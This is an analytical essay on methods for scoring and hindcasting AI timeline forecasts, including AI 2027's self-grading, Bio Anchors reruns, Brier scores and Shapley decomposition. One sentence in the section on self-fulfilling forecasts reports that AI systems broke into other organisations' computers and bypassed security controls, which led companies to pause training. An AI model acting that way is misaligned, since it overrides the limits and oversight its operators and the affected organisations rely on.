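Later knowledge can leak in at the first two steps. METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, so a hindcast from January 2023 that uses GPT-3's horizon relies on a number that nobody had then, measured on tasks that METR chose later. Guessed parameters are harder to protect, because anyone who sets a required horizon today knows how ChatGPT and its successors turned out. Later knowledge can also shape the model's structure, for example if a modeller adds a term for training on long tasks because the trend is known to have sped up in 2024. Few parts of the AI 2027 model could be tested in a strict hindcast, because its hand-set parameters come with no rule for setting them from older data.

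A hindcast that uses only today's well-known benchmarks will make progress look steadier and easier to predict than it was, because researchers tend to keep reporting tests on which AI systems are improving and lose interest in tests where scores stay flat. Choosing benchmarks from a list published before the hindcast's starting date avoids this bias.

Even a careful hindcast has few independent periods to test. METR's series starts with a system from 2019, so by 2025 it contained three separate two-year periods but no ten-year period. Starting a new hindcast every month would produce dozens of results, but they would share most of their data and tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers who forecast technology costs can pool the histories of many technologies, whereas AI forecasters have only one history.

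### A hindcast of benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six simple forecasting methods on past data. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on.

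Two of the methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's benchmark score directly from its training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. This measure is either PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. To prevent leaks, Pimpale and colleagues calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting and without later data.

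The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models in each period, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicts well here, although time doesn't make a model better. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because release date reflects both growing compute and better algorithms, while compute alone misses the algorithms. Their finding supports METR's choice to plot horizons against release date, at least over short periods. But some test periods lasted only two months, and each included few leading models. Picking the best of six methods on so little data also makes the winner look better than it is.

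Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the January 2026 scores of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. They used release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because PC-1 needs benchmark results that are not always available for the leading models.

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best available set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
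| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast |

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is about six points below the forecast for the best set-up, a smaller miss than the method's typical error in the hindcast. The score is much further from the lower forecast, for the simple set-up, so the method's apparent accuracy depends on which forecast a reader checks. The choice of set-up already made a large difference when the forecasts came out, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not accounted for models that do more computing while answering.

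There is less to learn from the other two forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey on the same benchmarks. The median respondent was about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, but 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate it, but they had little data to fit because few people had yet tried to get the best performance out of AI on Cybench. For RE-Bench, they expected AI to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome in the next few years would be consistent with the forecast.

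Earlier work suggests a limit to what such tests can support. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen compared training compute with results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), and could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, but not in a forecast of the automated coder, which has to do every part of the job and so arrives only when AI has learned the last part.

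### Climate models with the right emissions

An old forecast can be wrong because its equations were wrong or because the modeller put the wrong numbers into good equations. Climate scientists have a way to tell these apart. A climate model takes future emissions as an input and calculates the warming they cause. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explains that a model with perfect physics would still predict the wrong temperature if it assumed too much carbon dioxide, as some old models did.

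Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 to 2001. They tested each projection only on the years after it came out, up to 2017 at the latest, so nobody could have tuned the models to the test data. This comparison is stronger than a hindcast because, as the paper notes, climate modellers do not always keep their hindcasts independent of model tuning.

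They judged each projection twice. They first compared predicted and observed warming over time. Then they compared the warming for a given amount of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause:

implied response = warming ÷ change in human-caused forcing × forcing from doubled carbon dioxide

Dividing by the forcing removes most of the effect of wrong emissions, leaving the part that depends on the model's physics. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed the comparison over time, and 14 passed the comparison by forcing.

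James Hansen's 1988 climate projection, which he presented to the US Senate, illustrates the method. Its middle scenario predicted about 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it actually did, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model's response to forcing was roughly 20% too strong, which is within the margin of error.

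The correction can also count against a model. Five projections failed when compared with observations over time but passed when compared relative to forcing, while one from 1970 passed the first test and failed the second. Several models from the 1970s left out the time that oceans take to warm, which made their response too strong, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. These errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures were about right. The average skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, was 0.69 in both comparisons. Correcting the inputs therefore did not improve the old models' scores overall, but it showed which models had been accurate only because of offsetting errors.

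### Two AI forecasts with newer inputs

The compute-based AI models seem like good candidates for the same test. Cotra's biological anchors model put the median date around 2050, and Davidson's takeoff model put full automation of the economy around 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI it grew 10.7-fold.

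The retrospective traces Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was a single paper about six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra thought progress would be slower on harder, less clearly defined problems, so she assumed about 30%. The figure for leading AI systems turned out to be about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two-thirds of the miss came from the gap between 68% and 200%, and the rest came from her adjustment from 68% to 30%. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

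Astral Codex Ten takes many of its figures from John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025. The rerun, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gives somewhat different growth rates, about 2.5-fold a year in the original and 12-fold in Epoch AI's newer data. It also changes a second input, the effective compute that full automation requires, which it lowers from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. The results for each combination are:

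| | Original requirement | Lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Newer growth data | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Only the growth rates come from measurements. To calculate the lower requirement, Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then applied Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. The essay describes the 2.5% as hard to base on evidence and suggests a range of 1–10%. Its average date, after adding optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, is 2030.

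Epoch AI's numbers alone give a date of late 2034, not the 2030 that Astral Codex Ten attributes to them. Sarma and colleagues likewise say updated trends moved a forecast from 2040 to around 2030. If they mean this rerun, newer measurements explain only about five of those ten years, and a new guess explains most of the rest.

### Why a better date does not validate the model

The climate comparison could be checked against the warming that thermometers had recorded. The AI reruns can't be checked this way because they only replace one forecast with another, and the event they forecast hasn't happened. Nothing has yet disproved a date of 2050 either. Astral Codex Ten calls that date implausible because most current forecasts are earlier, and finds that the rerun's 2030 "matches the current vibes". But current forecasters have seen the same rapid growth in compute and algorithms, so their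 agreement is not independent evidence for Davidson's equations. Almost any model in which AGI arrives at a fixed amount of effective compute would give an earlier date if compute grew faster.

To copy the climate method, a forecaster would have to check the relationship between effective compute and what AI can do. Davidson's best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his model, is that AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. With the original requirement of 10³⁶ for all tasks, and a further factor of 100 between 1% and 20%, AI would automate 1% of tasks at 10³⁰. The rerun puts the systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷, a thousand times less, but includes a judgement that they could already automate 2.5% of research tasks. If that judgement is right, the original model was wrong about the relationship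 as well as about growth.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* resolves the conflict by resetting the requirement to fit the 2.5%, so that figure can no longer test the model. A new test would require measuring the share of tasks automated at a higher level of effective compute. The reset model implies a share of 20% at about 2 × 10²⁸, only 20 times the level of late 2024.

It is also debatable whether slow algorithmic progress was merely a wrong input. Climate modellers do not claim to predict emissions, which depend on politics and economics. But Davidson's model predicts algorithmic progress, using equations that link it to research spending, so a large error there is partly evidence against the equations. In Cotra's model, the problem may be the assumption of a single rate. Astral Codex Ten reports later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold between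 easy and hard tasks. If so, no single rate was correct, and the growth of "effective compute" depends on the task the forecaster has in mind.

The retrospective is more favourable to biological anchors than this. It argues that correcting one or two numbers would have produced an impressive forecast, and that the much-criticised anchors hardly mattered, since keeping only the most plausible one gives nearly the same date. It also allows that this may have been luck. But correcting one number after the fact assumes that the forecaster would have left the others unchanged. If Cotra had started with 200% a year and got a date around 2030, which few experts believed in 2020, she might have reconsidered her other guesses and raised the compute requirement. A hindcast of a model built on judgement would have to include that decision, which nobody can rerun.

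## Scoring published predictions as results arrive

A prediction published in advance can be scored without rerunning the model. Its authors fixed every number, including their guesses, when they published it, so they can't adjust them after seeing the results. But the prediction must be stated so that people can later agree on whether it came true, and few models produce such predictions without extra work.

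### Turning a model into checkable statements

Each run of a simulation gives a path for quantities such as the time horizon. To make a prediction, a modeller picks a date, collects every run's value for that date, and publishes the median, a range and the share of runs above some threshold. The modeller also has to name who will measure the result.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors model and now works at METR, published predictions of this kind in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median prediction for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

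Vague forecasts need a testable criterion and a deadline before they can be scored. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make this testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* His test was whether, by July 2027, AI could do virtually all AI research without human help and about as fast as people do. Anthropic had not given a clear probability, so he assumed about 50%, and he put his own estimate at about 6%.

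Greenblatt then worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. He compressed the AI 2027 schedule to 60% of its length. On that shorter schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September.

These milestones have dates and numbers but no agreed measurement. The AI Futures Project cites an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, which gave a geometric mean speedup of 4, and the later round of METR's developer study, which found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo's central estimate in August was 2. Anthropic was either ahead of the June milestone or well behind it, depending on which estimate a scorer uses.

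### Scores for numbers, probabilities and ranges

For a forecast of a number, a scorer can compare the error with that of a simple rule:

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

A skill score compares a forecast with a baseline. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Greenblatt's baseline for the end of 2026 was METR's long-run trend, which gave 16 hours. In November, press reports put the best systems at about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. Horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to count errors in doublings. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was 0.74 doublings too low and the baseline was 1.32 too low, so her skill score was 0.44. But METR had also reported a faster trend for 2024–2025, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months. Extending that trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 52 hours by November, which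 is 0.38 doublings too high. Against this baseline, Cotra's skill score was about −1. A scorer should therefore choose the baseline before seeing the results.

For probabilities, the two standard scores are

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Under both the Brier and log scores, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. For example, Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their 2026 revenue goals of $30 billion and $15 billion. Anthropic made $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. OpenAI was on course to reach its goal, as its annualised revenue had grown from about $20 billion at the start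 of the year to over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). If both companies succeed, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22. If either falls short, the scores are 0.64 and 1.61. The log score penalises confident mistakes far more, and is infinite if something happens that the forecaster had called impossible.

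Ranges need a check on coverage, the share of them that contain the result. If a forecaster gives ten 80% ranges, about eight should contain the result. Ten ranges make a weak test, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. A forecaster can also achieve high coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges. The interval score corrects for this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the range. If a benchmark result is 82%, a forecast of 60–80% scores 20 + 10 × 2 = 40, while a forecast of 40–95% contains the result but scores a worse 55.

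Predictions without probabilities are much harder to assess. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Either rate would be impressive if the forecasts were long shots but poor if they were nearly certain to come true.

### The AI 2027 authors grade their scenario

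*AI 2027* describes one imagined course of events, with dates and numbers but no probabilities, so Brier scores don't apply. In February 2026 two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, used a different measure in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they estimated a pace multiplier:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time reality took to reach it

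Both times are measured from publication in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which gives a pace of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. If the scenario's date means the end of June, the pace is nearly 0.5. Lifland later gave the project's own figure as 0.44. Over such short periods, interpreting a date as a few weeks later can raise the score by half.

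The authors used the end of 2025 as their cutoff. These were some of the results:

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| 80% time horizon, against a central model run | – | – | 1.04 |
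| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | – | – | 0.66 |

The prediction for SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the authors made the prediction. Their forecast was wrong by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 2.5.

The two figures for the time horizon compare the same measurements with different curves. One is the curve in the published graph, which no version of the model had produced. The other is the central run, which comes from the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Real horizons kept up with the central run, but this is a weak test of the 2027 date, because runs with much later dates can follow almost the same path for the first nine months.

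The end of 2026 is a harder test. In the central run, the 80% horizon reaches about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Naam puts the measured value at four hours in early 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 120 hours by December would take almost five doublings in about nine months, roughly twice as many as METR's latest doubling time of 110 days allows. In the newer AI Futures Model, adjusted by hand to match the scenario's pace, the horizon is about a year at the same date. "On pace with AI 2027" can therefore refer to either of two horizons that differ more than 15-fold.

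### The odd score for R&D uplift

The quantity that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had the lowest pace, at 17%. In comments under an article on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that this speedup had grown about as fast as expected, and that the score was low because the starting level had been overestimated.

Suppose forecasters think that AI multiplies research speed by 1.10 today and predict 1.20 in nine months, but the true values turn out to be 1.03 and 1.12. This uplift grew by 0.09 instead of the predicted 0.10, or 90% as much. But the forecast line reached 1.12 after only 1.8 months, so the pace multiplier is 1.8 ÷ 9, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but the 90% measures only growth, while the 20% also includes the error in the starting point, which does put reality behind the forecast.

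Lifland added that nobody observes uplift directly, so the authors were comparing their old guess with a new one.

### How weighting changes the result

The authors concluded that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They sorted 15 predictions into categories, scored each category and averaged the scores, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace.

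Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they are most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and because they can measure capabilities directly. That is a good reason to give compute less weight, but it doesn't show that every category should count equally. The next table uses the project's method of stretching the calendar, which assumes that coding is automated at the start of 2027 in the original scenario.

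| Average used | Pace | Coding automated, if the pace stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the date by 11 months. The authors also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for this, the date implied by the headline figure moved from the end of 2027 to mid-2028. That adjustment made the grading depend on that model's assumptions about how progress works.

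The scenario was faster than Lifland, one of its authors, expected, since he had forecast a superhuman coder in 2030. Progress at a constant 37% or so of the scenario's pace would reach that milestone in the middle of 2030. By that rough comparison, the 65% pace in 2025 was slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's forecast implied, so it also doesn't mean that the authors' forecasts were too fast.

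### Regrading during 2026

In a note added in July 2026, the authors raised their estimate to about 75%. The August grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

These figures don't show that progress sped up by a particular amount, because the set of predictions changed. The AI Futures Project removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a record of forecasting skill has to keep them so that it still includes the earlier misses.

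But some of the change was real. Lifland commented at Second Thoughts that valuations had gone from 44% of the scenario's pace to roughly on trend within a few months, and that revenue had moved further ahead. The scenario put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue already amounted to $67 billion a year.

The written story did less well. The authors judged its account of coding automation in early 2026 to be very accurate, but the events of its mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates on acquiring compute, had not happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. They wondered whether they should have chosen another measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

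In November the uplift result reversed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was making the company's AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The scenario reached that level five months later, so the pace on this measure was about 125% of the scenario's. Part of the jump from 17% arises because the February score used the authors' guess about software research, while the November figure covers all AI progress at one company and uses a different index.

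The same estimate can be used to score the AI Futures Model, which is rarely possible. In August the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. If the estimate is right, the Brier score is at least 0.92 and the log score at least 3.2, both very bad. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speedup, of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

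This test has two weaknesses. Nobody chose the threshold of 1.7 before METR published, and a threshold chosen to match a surprising result will always make the forecast look bad. METR's range for the acceleration is also wide, so the result is uncertain. If there were only an even chance that the true speedup was 1.7 or more, the forecast's expected Brier score would be about 0.46, slightly better than the 0.5 from answering 0% or 100% at random but much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%.

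### How other forecasters did

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed provides forecasts from people who did not write the scenario, which can be compared with the scenario's own. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

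| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
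| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last question is the only one on which predicting "no change" would have beaten the median. Coverage averages 77%, close to the intended 80%, but it is far too low for revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting value for revenue, which was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting value.

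The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three levels, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are weak evidence about forecasting skill, though. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

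Even the benchmark results needed judgement. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and the revision doubled the median forecast's error. Errors also depended on when respondents answered. OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

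The most important comparison for using such scores to judge long-range models is between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the research benchmarks. The later group was slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). As with the required horizon in the small model, people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

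Cotra came third in the survey, but she too had predicted revenue of about $17 billion. For 2026, her median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue was $110 billion, with a 60% range from $60 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue in August and Anthropic's in the third quarter already added up to about $107 billion, so the result will probably be above her median and inside her range.

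She also named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It seemed close to making a four-minute film but was still far from planning a 100-guest wedding. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

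Two tasks were hard to judge. AI systems had proved new theorems, but Cotra had asked for a publishable mathematics paper, and critics doubted that AI could write one unaided. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party, although one might have been able to. If the year had ended in August with neither task counted as done, her Brier score would have been 0.16, which is what a calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities. Counting only the paper as done would worsen the score to 0.22, while counting only the party would improve it to 0.10. Her interpretation of a single task could therefore make her score better or worse than expected.

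The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares two rounds of answers about AI's impact in 2040. In the spring of 2026, the panel expected a greater impact than it had nine months earlier. Results at the end of 2026 cannot show which round was more accurate about 2040, and agreement with the later answers does not show that a forecast was right.

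### Problems with self-grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and how they resolved it, so others can check their work. They have little freedom in scoring numbers such as revenue, but more in scoring the story's qualitative predictions. They described most of these as on pace, including several about "Agent-1", an AI system that a fictional company finishes training in late 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that on the project's own graph, Agent-1 had an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. Real systems at the time managed about an hour at most.

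Other predictions were too easy. The authors admit that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A fair count would leave such statements out. Self-grading can also be too harsh, as the authors believe happened with uplift. A grader who knows what a prediction was supposed to mean can read it more generously or more strictly than its words require.

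Outside graders have to make similar choices. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". Even a month's delay on a four-month forecast means that progress ran at 0.8 times the predicted pace, which would postpone the automation of coding by about five months if it continued. The reviewer also used a newer version of one benchmark than the scenario named.

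Independence is also a matter of degree in such a small field. Epoch AI wrote its review of the survey with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra all commented on Greenblatt's draft about Anthropic. Shared expertise probably improved both pieces, but a group with similar views may miss an assumption that all its members accept.

### Fifteen predictions may carry the evidence of two

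Graders often treat a long list of predictions as a large sample. If one cause affects many of them, it isn't. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the average of n predictions is only as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 15 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI 2027, but it is probably high within categories. A shortage of chips would affect most of the seven compute predictions at once, and enthusiasm among investors raises valuations and spending together.

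Scoring more predictions of the same kind adds little information. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number provides no more information than two independent ones. Graders learn more by adding predictions about quantities with different causes, such as how long companies take to adopt AI or how often staff accept its work without changes.

### Accurate benchmarks and wrong conclusions

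A forecaster can predict a measure correctly and still be wrong about what it implies. Naam argues that this happened with time horizons. Naam adjusts Google's and OpenAI's data on their own staff's work for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in the original AI 2027 forecast are more than 100 times as long.

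If the doubling time is steady, a constant 100-fold gap delays a forecast by fewer than seven doublings, or about two years at METR's current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow. In the company data, staff may give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which would bias the success rate on tasks of a given length downward. AI 2027 also anticipated some gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

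METR's findings at Anthropic, by contrast, suggest a large effect on real research. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs, and that their analysis doesn't determine AI's share. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the redacted report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that access like METR's largely depends on company policy. The companies hold the data needed to score the scenario's most important prediction.

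### Forecasts that change what happens

An AI forecast can influence its own outcome. A forecast of imminent danger may lead governments or companies to slow AI development, which would make the forecast look wrong. It may also persuade investors and rival companies to hurry, which would make it look right.

The AI 2027 authors are trying to bring about the first effect. The AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing AI development in July and August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. The November forecast came with a call for an industry-wide pause. If policymakers follow this advice and no automated researcher arrives in 2027, it will be unclear whether the forecast was wrong or the advice delayed the milestone.

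Forecasters can deal with this by making predictions conditional. In August the AI Futures Project stated that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Until then, its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some authors had assumed none. Anyone scoring the earlier forecasts has to guess which assumption applied.

The condition soon mattered because two AI companies paused some of their training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies acted after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers or bypassed security controls, so the pauses are not evidence that forecasts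 changed anyone's behaviour.

Under a strict reading, the condition failed as soon as a leading developer chose to stop, and no later result could count against the forecast. It would be more useful to subtract the lost time from the elapsed time. If a pause took up one month of the 20 since publication, a measured pace of 75% would become 79%. That change is smaller than the change from switching from category averages to single predictions, and a pause of this length cannot explain a milestone that arrives years late.

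Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers collective action to slow or stop AI development possible, and it would lengthen any timeline. A long pause would be hard to allow for when scoring a forecast. Climate scientists could correct old projections because they had measured greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody can measure how fast AI would have progressed without the pause, so the correction would have to come from a forecasting model, possibly the one under test. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two predictions in advance, one for uninterrupted development and one for what they expect to happen. The second could be scored in every case, and the first only if any pause was shorter than a limit they had also stated in advance.

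## Finding out why a forecast moved

A reader can examine a revised forecast on the day it comes out, without waiting for results to score it. Anyone with both versions of the model can rerun the old one with one change at a time and see how far each change moves the predicted date. If the forecast follows the data, most of the movement should come from new data.

The changes fall into four kinds:

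- New observations are results that did not exist before, such as the time horizon of a newly released system.
- New measurement methods give different values for the same systems, as METR's January suite did.
- New model structure means different equations, including repairs to faulty code.
- New judgement changes a number that nobody has measured, such as the required horizon.

### A division worked by hand

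The small model from the beginning can be used to show how to do this. If the current horizon is 1.5 hours, the doubling time is 5.5 months and the milestone requires a horizon of 6,000 hours, or three work-years, the wait is log₂(6,000 ÷ 1.5) × 5.5, about 66 months. The forecaster then cuts the doubling time to four months and the required horizon to 2,000 hours, which shortens the wait to 41.5 months. Kokotajlo made these two changes in April 2026, but the calculation is only an illustration and leaves out most of the AI Futures Model.

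The date has moved by 24.3 months. How much of this comes from each change depends on which one the forecaster makes first.

| Order of changes | Due to faster doubling | Due to lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first | 17.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Requirement first | 15.6 months | 8.7 months |
| Average of the two | 16.8 months | 7.5 months |

Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.58 doublings. This brings the forecast forward by 8.7 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months, but by only 6.3 months if the forecaster has already shortened the doubling time to four months. The difference of 2.4 months comes from the two changes combined, but applying them one at a time attributes all of it to whichever is applied first.

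Averaging over every possible order splits the shared part evenly. Economists call the result the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from cooperation. Four changes can be made in 24 orders, but they produce only 16 different versions of the model, so the modeller needs 16 runs. If the model is a simulation, each version should use the same random draws, or chance differences will look like effects of the changes.

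### Model outputs and the authors' own views

Both dates in a comparison also have to be the same kind of estimate. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) complains that newspapers compared the year the project once thought most likely, 2027, with the date its new model gave at median parameters. Several also presented the website's default date as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters.

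A forecast's date can move because its authors report a different statistic, even if their views haven't changed. The original time-horizon method gave January 2027 when every input was set to its median, but the median of all its simulations was August 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were meant to show what the authors thought most likely, and that it was debatable whether that meant the median or the mode.

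The next table separates the model's effect on the forecast from the effect of its authors' assumptions. The first row is for the superhuman coder milestone, and the others are for the automated coder, which is slightly easier.

| Forecast made | Model output, Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall median | Kokotajlo's overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 or December 2028, depending on the method | 2030 | 2028 |
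| December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | – | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |

The April 2026 update gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, not mid-2032, so he revised it by one and a half to two years.

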